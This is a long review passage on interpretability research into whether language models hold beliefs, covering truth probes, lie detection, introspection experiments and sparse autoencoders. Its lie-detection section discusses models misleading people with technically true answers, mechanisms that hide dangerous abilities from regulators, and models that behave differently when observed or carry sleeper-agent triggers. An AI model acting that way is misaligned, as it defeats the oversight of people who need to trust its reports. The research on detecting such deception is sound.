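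| Coherence | the values for related statements fit together logically | whether the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1 |
| Uniformity | the same kind of representation works across subjects and phrasings | a probe's accuracy on topics and sentence forms it was not trained on |
| Use | the model relies on the representation in producing its output | the effect of changing the representation during a run |

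A belief probe's accuracy should be judged only on what the model could know, because beliefs can be false. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, a good belief probe should classify it as true, but training on true and false labels penalises the probe for doing so. High accuracy on difficult questions could also count against the probe if it shows that the probe is working out answers that the model hasn't.

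Coherence applies to conjunctions as well as negations. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give no more than 0.9 to the claim that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. Conjunctions would be a fairer test of contrast-consistent search than negation, because researchers trained the probe to pass the negation test, which makes passing it weak evidence.

How a model uses information matters because a probe is trained to make accurate predictions whatever the model does with the same information. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrated the problem in 2023 by comparing a probe to the nephew of a man whose stock tips are always wrong. The nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing the tips. His forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they are not what his uncle believes, as the uncle's own investments would show.

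Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a representation can satisfy each criterion to different degrees, and that the more fully it does so, "the more helpful it is to think of the representation as belief-like". This graded standard suits the evidence better than a yes-or-no verdict, since a direction might be accurate about cities and coherent under negation but useless for arithmetic. However, two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the representation a belief, because no rule sets how much each criterion counts. Reporting the results for the four criteria separately avoids most of that dispute.

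### Tests across tasks and phrasings

Most recent work concerns uniformity. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on statements that require different numbers of steps to check. Some state one fact about a city, some require counting how many cities on a list are in a given country, and some are equations with up to three operations. The table gives ranking probabilities for layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would score 0.5.

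| Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | below 0.65 |

The direction that separates correct sums from incorrect ones also separates true statements about cities from false ones. This is strong evidence for some uniformity across subjects, because the two kinds of statements have little wording in common. But the direction does not generalize to longer lists, even within a subject on which the model is usually accurate.

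The failure on five cities is more damaging than the failure on three-step equations. Few people could tell at a glance whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, and they would have no belief about it until they worked it out. The same may be true of a model that has to judge the equation in a single pass. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so the probes may have failed on three-step equations because the models couldn't compute the answers. For five cities, a probe trained on that task scored 0.82, so the activations did carry information about whether the statements were true, along a direction that the two-city probe had missed. The harder statements were also longer, which complicates the comparison.

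Phrasing also affected the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues presented some statements alone and others after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles. But directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned. The model may process a statement differently when it has to assess it, in which case a probe trained on bare statements could miss the assessment that affects the answer.

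Other recent studies have reached similar conclusions. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to general knowledge questions. Ying and colleagues (2026) found a boundary between types of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes were fragile when statements were altered to look less like familiar text.

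*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports evidence for the belief reading. Small models separated true from false statements with a score of 0.795 on a dataset of facts they often know and 0.656 on a more ambiguous one. For facts the models didn't know, true and false statements overlapped. A direction that tracks what a model takes to be true should show this pattern, because a model has no settled view about facts it never learned. A direction that tracks how familiar a statement sounds might also show it.

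Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that adding a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. This is compatible with the model having beliefs, since a person who learns something relevant should also change their mind. But the probe's direction might instead track whether a statement follows from the preceding text, regardless of what the model would output about it in other contexts.

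All four models that Poulis and colleagues studied had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. It is uncertain whether larger or reasoning models have more uniform truth directions.

### Falsehood and impossibility

A truth probe with two labels has to classify every sentence as true or false, even though some false sentences could not be true under any circumstances and some sentences, such as "This sentence is false", have no clear truth value. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, points out that a false statement can be coherent. "Paris is in Italy" describes a possible situation, while "a figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle" does not.

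Lee gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model 85 sentences based on 17 philosophical cases and asked it to label each one as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined. Every problematic sentence had a coherent counterpart on a similar subject, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model chose the expected label for 55.3% of the sentences. It labeled 58 of them paradoxes, including 12 of the 24 direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent sentences.

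Linear probes separated coherent from incoherent sentences better than the model's labels did. The probes' accuracy, averaged over the two groups so that guessing scores 50%, peaked at 79% in layer 18, compared with 67% for the labels. Lee kept all versions of a case together in either the training or the test data, and probes that saw only a sentence's length or its words and letters scored at most 54%. The model therefore seems to detect that something is wrong with a sentence more reliably than it identifies what is wrong.

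A direction that separates true sentences from false ones might track truth, or it might track how well a sentence fits an ordinary reading. Researchers who study truth directions therefore have another explanation to rule out, and impossible sentences could help them distinguish the two.

Lee acknowledges several limitations. The experiment does not show that the model has a single concept of impossibility, because a liar sentence and a square circle are incoherent in different ways. Lee also did not intervene on the information, so the experiment cannot show whether it affects the model's answer. Every coherent sentence was written as a control, so a probe might have picked up some other difference between controls and philosophical puzzles. The study tested only one small model, with one prompt, in English.

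### Propositions and attitudes

Even if a model used a uniform truth direction, that would not settle whether it has beliefs. Philosophers distinguish between a proposition, such as that the house is on fire, and an attitude towards it. Someone may believe that the house is on fire, fear it, imagine it or intend to bring it about. Williams and colleagues consider it an important and neglected question whether AI systems contain anything that corresponds to these different attitudes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should aim to explain AI systems in terms of such attitudes.

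Saying that "the model believes that Paris is in France" means claiming both that some internal structure represents the proposition that Paris is in France and that the model's attitude toward that proposition is belief.

A truth probe is limited evidence for the first claim. It produces one number, which may be the same for "Paris is in France" and "Berlin is in Germany", so the direction can't by itself represent the content of either sentence. Something else has to represent Paris, France and the relation between them in the right combination. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" involve the same animals and the same action, so a network that encoded these only as separate items could not distinguish the two sentences. A powerful probe might also combine the items itself, producing an answer that can be computed from the activations but isn't encoded in them.

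Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether and how models build representations of whole propositions out of smaller parts. Mácha, in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that current models have no internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false. He thinks they state falsehoods so fluently because truth can't constrain what they write. Marks and Tegmark's interventions suggest that information about truth does affect some outputs, though that information need not take the form of a represented proposition. This makes the strongest version of Mácha's view hard to maintain.

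The second claim raises the question of whose attitude a probe detects. Suppose a model is continuing a story in which Paris is in Italy. An internal state might mark "Paris is in Italy" as true in the story, as what the narrator thinks, or as what the model accepts. The experiment with Alice shows that a search for truth can find one person's opinion instead. To distinguish belief from pretence, researchers would have to check whether the state also guides the model's answers outside the story.

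Shanahan (2022) argues that a bare language model only predicts which words follow others, and so has no beliefs in the full sense. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this describes the model's task but leaves open how the model performs it. Tracking the truth may help a model predict text, as Azaria and Mitchell's example of the sun and the Earth suggests. Whether a given model does so is an empirical question.

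Goldstein and Levinstein think the harder question is whether models have stable dispositions to act. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, look for shelter or postpone a walk, depending on the circumstances. Most theories of belief require a link like this between representation and action. Goldstein and Levinstein find that language models' behaviour in games suggests plans of this kind, but don't consider the evidence decisive. Probing a model while it reads single sentences can't settle the question, because it shows little about what the model would do in other situations.

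### Lie detection

These distinctions matter most when researchers want to know whether a model is lying. On the standard definitions that Williams and colleagues give, lying means asserting something one does not believe, and deceiving means intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. A lie detector based on a truth probe flags statements that the model asserts but the probe classifies as false.

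A mismatch between a model's output and its activations isn't necessarily a lie. Azaria and Mitchell explain that a model can produce a falsehood without any plan to mislead, because it writes one word at a time and can't take words back. Once it has written "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of", it can't finish correctly, because the town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. The model writes "Niger", and its activations may then indicate that the sentence is false. A detector could usefully flag this error, but calling it a lie would attribute an intention that the experiment didn't measure. The same applies to falsehoods in fiction, jokes and role play.

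A model's answer may also contradict its internal judgement because the answer format is awkward. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) found that a model's judgement can remain readable from its activations even when its stated verdict changes. The disruption occurs late in the network, after the judgement becomes readable, and the study identifies a small set of directions that separates the judgement from its expression.

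A model can also deceive without stating anything false. Someone who hasn't finished a report, when asked if it is done, might answer "I worked on it all weekend", which is true but misleading. In experiments on three open models, Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some of them could reliably mislead this way. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag such an answer. Detecting this kind of deception requires evidence about what the model is trying to make the listener believe, which is a different proposition from the one it states.

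One could avoid these problems by counting any persistently misleading output as deception, whatever happens inside the model. Williams and colleagues note that doing so means giving up the idea behind detecting lies from a model's internal states.

Another obstacle is that most of a lie detector's alarms can be false when lies are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's statements is a lie, and a detector correctly classifies 83% of lies and 83% of honest statements, matching Azaria and Mitchell's best average accuracy. Among 10,000 statements, it would catch 83 of the 100 lies but also flag 1,683 honest statements, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. The detector could still help people decide which statements to check, but an alarm alone would be poor grounds for accusing a model of lying.

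Developers who found a mechanism for concealment would also have to decide what to do about it. Williams and colleagues compare a mechanism that hides dangerous abilities from regulators with one that withholds the home addresses of public figures. Both withhold information the model has, and a detector might flag them the same way, but developers should remove the first and probably keep the second.

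## Arguments for combining behavioural, computational and philosophical frameworks

To decide whether a model believes that Paris is in France, researchers need to know how the model behaves, which internal structures produce that behaviour, and what would count as a belief. Each question requires different methods, and answering one does not answer the others.

| Framework | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
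|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | the pattern of successes and errors that needs explaining | which of many possible mechanisms produces the pattern |
| Analysis of internals | the parts of a network and their effects on one another | what those parts stand for |
| Philosophy | criteria for calling something a representation, a belief or an explanation | whether a given network meets the criteria |

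### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to combine such work by studying any information-processing system at three levels. At the computational level, researchers ask what the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, they ask how it encodes its inputs and outputs and what steps turn one into the other. At the implementational level, they ask which physical parts carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds prices because that is how a shop works out a bill. It may use decimal or binary digits, and it may do the arithmetic with gears or electronics.

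Marr's terms can confuse newcomers because most analysis of a network's internal computations belongs to his two lower levels, not the one he called computational.

In the agreement example, BERT's task at the top level is to choose the verb form that matches the subject, because verbs in the training text usually agree with their subjects. At the middle level, BERT might register the subject's number and carry it to the verb, or it might use the number of the nearest noun. The bottom level consists of the directions and attention heads that carry out the algorithm. Researchers use behavioural tests to describe the task, and BERT's errors help them choose between the two algorithms. They then intervene on the directions and attention heads to test a hypothesis about the algorithm. The claim that a direction represents the subject's number connects the two lower levels, because it gives a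 physical structure the role of a variable in an algorithm. Philosophical criteria mainly specify when a structure has that role.

The scheme fits neural networks less neatly than cash registers. A cash register's maker decides what it is for, whereas BERT learned to fill in missing words, and researchers only later chose grammatical agreement as a task to study. What counts as the bottom level is also relative, because a network's weights implement an algorithm for agreement but also define calculations that many kinds of chip can carry out.

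### Looking down, around and up

Williams and colleagues consider it misleading to present interpretability as an alternative to studying behaviour, as some researchers do because two networks can behave alike and work differently. They follow the philosopher William Bechtel, who in 2009 advised scientists to look "down, around and up" for mechanisms. Looking down means taking a mechanism apart, looking around means working out how the parts fit together, and looking up means studying the situation in which the whole mechanism operates.

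Interpretability researchers mostly study a network's parts and how they are organised. They already rely on behaviour when they replace an activation and measure the effect on the output, but Williams and colleagues think that behavioural studies can contribute more. Such studies can discover an ability or a failure that nobody had thought to explain, and describe exactly when it occurs. They can also rule out mechanisms, because different algorithms produce different patterns of errors. For example, a network that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun should wrongly choose a plural verb after "The man with the children", and a researcher can test this without examining its activations.

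The case for including philosophy rests largely on examples of it helping earlier research. Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism of truth probes, for instance, led Marks and Tegmark to build better datasets and to test whether models use the directions found by probing. Research on causal abstraction draws on philosophical theories of causation. These examples show that some researchers found philosophy useful, though nobody can say how the research would have gone without it.

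### The case for putting behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that interpretability should start from what models do across a wide range of realistic contexts, and that internal analysis is only part of it, and not the largest part.

They criticise a common procedure in which researchers list the functions of a mental state such as belief, find an internal state that performs them, and conclude that the model has beliefs. Their main objection is that different mental states can share the listed functions. One of their examples is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A builder who thinks a beam is probably sound may treat it as weak if it will hold up a roof, but as sound if it will hold up a shelf. What she accepts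 changes with the stakes, while her belief about the beam stays the same.

Like a belief, an acceptance can guide behaviour, apply across subjects and fit with other acceptances. Researchers can't distinguish the two using a probe trained on sentences labelled true or false. They would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and record which changes the model's behaviour.

Friedman and Duede also describe internal evidence that supports two opposite conclusions. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words influence the line well before its end. Even if the model settles on "hat", the feature for "cat" still affects how it completes the task. Iwan Williams, who is first author on *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argued in separate work that this differs from a human intention, which involves committing to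 one plan. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a good plan B open. Tracing the features more precisely would not decide between these readings, but finding out what the model does when its first plan fails would help more.

Some proponents of combining these frameworks take their model of good practice from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish produce an electric field, sense objects through distortions in it, and adjust it when another fish might interfere. Researchers had mapped this adjustment by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish hunting, they learned that whole-body signals mainly serve communication, while prey produces narrow, local ones. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

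Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. In one study they cite, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This result matters to anyone who deploys such a model, whether or not the model has beliefs.

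The fish example is a good argument for studying behaviour early, but it doesn't show that internal analysis matters less. The observations of hunting were valuable because they led researchers to a mechanism. Behavioural tests are also limited, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and success in one context does not guarantee success in another. For example, testers who never include a "sleeper agent" model's trigger will see only normal behaviour, whereas the linear detector described earlier needs no example of the trigger.

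### How the evidence on introspection changed

People often learn about their own minds by introspection, and language models also make statements about their internal states. According to Williams and colleagues, the first studies of these self-reports, in 2022, measured only their accuracy. An accurate report is weak evidence of introspection, because a model can correctly say that it is a transformer if it learned this from its training data. Philosophers, including Robert Long, pointed out that researchers also had to ask whether a model has privileged access, meaning access to its own states that an outside observer lacks.

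Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), including Long, tested this experimentally in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. If the records were all that mattered, the second model should predict the first as well as the first predicted itself. In one comparison, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. When the team changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed to match.

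The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. A model might also predict its answer by silently working it out and then reporting one of the answer's properties, which would not require knowing how it reached the answer. Binder and colleagues note that one of the 2022 studies had already tested predictions across models, so the idea was not wholly new.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models can judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. A model might infer a high temperature from its own erratic text, but anyone else reading the text could do the same. The models sometimes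 appeared to introspect under a looser definition, but they did not meet the stricter one.

These studies compared answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, changed the internal states themselves. To obtain a vector for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activation after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words:

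v = activation for "bread" − average activation for other words

He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added a multiple of v while it answered. He could check the model's report because he had chosen the concept. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition excluded cases in which the model could have noticed its own odd output.

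Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random vectors worked less well, leading to reports of an injection in only 9 of 100 trials even when they were much stronger.

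Lindsey's score counts a trial as a success only if the model both notices an injection and names the concept, so it doesn't show whether one process does both. Adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread whatever the question. Suppose an injection makes a model say "yes", it notices one, in half of all trials and, independently, makes it name "bread" in a quarter of all trials. The model would succeed in 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of trials, even if whatever produced the "yes" had no access to the concept.

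In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the philosopher Lederman and the linguist Mahowald (2026) separated the ability to detect an injected concept from the ability to name it. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

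Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common error. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things rather than things related to the concept, and this was still true of Qwen when Lederman and Mahowald excluded the "apple" guesses. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect related mistakes, such as "flour" or "cake" in place of "bread".

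Two further experiments changed one ability more than the other:

| Change to the experiment | Reporting an injection | Naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Making Qwen appear to have said the word beforehand | up to 11.4 points more often | up to 17.7 points more often |
| The same for Llama | up to 7.8 points more often | up to 9.3 points more often |
| Ending Qwen's injection before it answers | little change | much less often for injections in later layers |

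The timing of Qwen's guesses supported the same conclusion. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without reliable access to what it is, and then make up or infer the content. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

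Even the claim that Qwen detects injected thoughts needs care. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this happened less. At one of these layers, Qwen still said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of reporting real injections, but they suggest that part of the effect is a readiness to agree with strange claims. In an earlier version of the paper, they took the gap between Qwen's reports about itself and about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this reading after finding that prompts about Qwen itself also produced few reports when they were as long as the prompts about another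 model, so prompt length explained much of the gap.

Results from smaller models vary. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general shift towards "yes" explains the whole effect in small open models, since injections raised the score for "yes" just as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Llama-70B had to distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt and from no change. It labelled injections as prompt manipulation about as often as it labelled them correctly.

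Williams and colleagues write that Lindsey's results establish content-agnostic introspection but not content-sensitive introspection. This goes slightly too far, because Lederman and Mahowald did not test Claude, which may work differently. Their results do show that Lindsey's design can't by itself establish access to the content. Lindsey had also suspected that, after random or reversed injections, models made up the words they named even when they had detected something.

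Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Latent Introspection*. They injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The mutual information between the injected concept and the one recovered rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17 if all nine were equally common. They argue that this rules out generic noise. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injection can persist and make its concept more probable without the model recognising it as injected. Their reply applies the earlier distinction between information and use to whatever produces the self-report.

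*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that several directions in the feed-forward layers together detect anomalies, and that this ability appears only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing directions involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, so the paper concludes that models have more of this ability than they normally show.

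Each step depended on more than one framework. Researchers used philosophers' distinctions between accuracy and access, and between noticing a change and knowing its content, to decide what to separate. They then used injection to create an internal state whose content they knew, counted the wrong answers, and found that most were "apple". A careful experimenter might have reached the same result without a philosopher, but not with the original measure of accuracy.

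### Whether there is one correct decomposition

The frameworks are also relevant to a dispute about sparse autoencoders. Researchers choose how many units an autoencoder's dictionary has, and a larger dictionary often has several narrower features in place of one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues (2023) called this feature splitting. Nobody has a principled way to choose the right dictionary size.

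English pronouns show how two decompositions can fit the same activations equally well. Suppose a network's activation for a pronoun is the sum of one direction for person (first, second or third) and one for number (singular or plural). A dictionary of five units, three for person and two for number, can describe each of the six combinations with two active units. A dictionary of six units, one for each combination, needs only one active unit each time. Both reproduce the activations perfectly, but autoencoders are trained to keep the number of active units low, so training may well produce the six-unit dictionary.

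Realists think one decomposition is correct. Williams and colleagues find this assumption in surveys of the field that refer to "the true, disentangled features" or to "carving neural networks at their joints". For realists, feature splitting means the tools have not yet found the real parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features are not a unique decomposition and so are underdetermined as mechanisms. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) adds that without a known right answer, researchers can't verify whether a unit is genuine or an artefact of reconstruction.

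Pluralists, including Williams and colleagues, judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and control the network for a particular purpose. They point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the real level. In the pronoun example, the better dictionary depends on the question. The larger dictionary is better for explaining the ending of "walks", because it has a single unit for the combination of third person and singular. The choice between "-self" and "-selves" depends only on number, so the smaller dictionary, which has a single unit for number, is better there.

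The realist can reply that the network either has a component that reads number separately from person or doesn't, and that an intervention could show which. This is right, and a pluralist can agree, because the answer depends on the network even though the choice of question depends on the researcher's purpose. Some cases also have a known right answer, such as the artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues built from a list of directions. But nobody built a language model's activations that way, so there may be no such list to recover.

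The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. If the list depends on the size of the dictionary, checking every feature on one list does not guarantee that another list would contain nothing dangerous. A pluralist would have to show that the chosen features predict the behaviour people are worried about.

### Objections to combining the frameworks

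Critics often complain that philosophy is too remote from experiments. Williams and colleagues accept this for philosophers who argue mainly from first principles, but reply that many others work closely with the evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann, for example, repeated the truth-probe experiments on negated sentences.

Williams and colleagues accept that scientists can answer philosophical questions about their own field, but argue that they often lack the training and don't know the literature, so they risk reinventing old ideas. They add that philosophers can more easily question basic assumptions because they don't do the technical work. This second argument is weaker, since people who don't do the technical work can also more easily miss a flaw in an experiment. The retracted reading of Qwen's "direct access" depended on the length of a prompt, which researchers could discover only by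 running more experiments. But Williams and colleagues do ask philosophers to learn the technical side, and recommend that philosophers and scientists supervise students and write papers together.

A more serious difficulty is that the frameworks may conflict, and there is no rule for resolving the conflict. For example, the championship version of Othello-GPT did well when researchers probed it for the board state but badly when they tested it on unexpected moves. Philosophical theories also disagree with one another, as Neander's and Millikan's do about the nearest-noun unit.

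Some of these conflicts disappear once researchers state what they are claiming. For example, Othello-GPT's activations can carry information about the board even if the network performs poorly on unfamiliar games. In other cases, the competing interpretations predict different behaviour, as belief and acceptance do when the stakes change, so an experiment can help decide between them. However, measuring the nearest-noun unit will not decide between Neander's and Millikan's theories. The lack of a general rule for resolving these conflicts is a reason to keep the different kinds of findings separate, but it does not justify gathering only one kind.

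### Whether talk of representation adds anything

The most radical objection is that a complete causal description would make talk of representation unnecessary. If researchers know which inputs activate a direction in BERT, and that this direction raises the score of "wave", it is unclear what they add by saying that it represents a plural subject.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what the concept of representation helps neuroscientists do. He argues that it lets them use the structure of something outside a system as a model of the causes inside it. Most philosophers instead assume that explanations based on representation work by attributing a special property to part of the brain, so they try to define that property.

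In one thought experiment, someone finds a computer on a beach. They could describe its voltages and wires, but the computer is much easier to understand if they treat some voltages as 1s and others as 0s, and a group of parts as a gate that computes "and". A real example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of heavenly bodies. Researchers describe a pin and slot inside it by reference to the moon's varying motion, and from this they can work out what the part must do. Similarly, a mouse's brain must calculate the shortest way home from the distances and directions the mouse has travelled, and the geometry of that problem suggests which calculations to look for.

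Talk of representation also helps researchers decide which failures to leave out of a model. A model of face recognition that included every error due to tiredness or distraction would be more accurate but harder to learn from. On Richmond's account, calling a response a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern that scientists want to explain. They can still study departures that reveal something about the mechanism, which may include seeing a face in an electrical outlet.

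Richmond calls his approach "methodological nominalism" because it sets aside the question of what representation is. It resembles the deflationary view of the philosopher Frances Egan, who treats representational descriptions as a "gloss" on theories that are not themselves about representation. The gloss connects a mathematical description of the brain with the abilities that the description is meant to explain. Richmond doesn't regard his view as anti-realist, because the brain structures are real, the causal claims can be true or false, and a representational explanation fails if the causal model it leads to is inaccurate.

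For BERT, this account explains why the label "subject's number" is useful even when researchers already know the direction's effect on "wave". It suggests further experiments, such as the test with "himself" and "themselves". It also affects how Harding's third criterion applies, because whether the nearest-noun unit misrepresents the subject depends partly on what researchers want to explain. "Nearest noun" describes the unit's responses more accurately, but "subject" explains why the unit is usually helpful. Geiger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about algorithms.

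The account is less satisfying when people want to know whether a model is lying. It may be useful to describe a model as believing something, but a regulator would want to know whether the description will hold in the next conversation. Richmond can reply that a useful description has to predict and generalise well, which is what the regulator needs. On his view, though, once researchers know how the model's internal states cause its behaviour and how far that knowledge generalises, there is no further fact about representation to discover. Philosophers who look for a definition disagree, because they want to know what it takes for a state to be about Paris in the first place.
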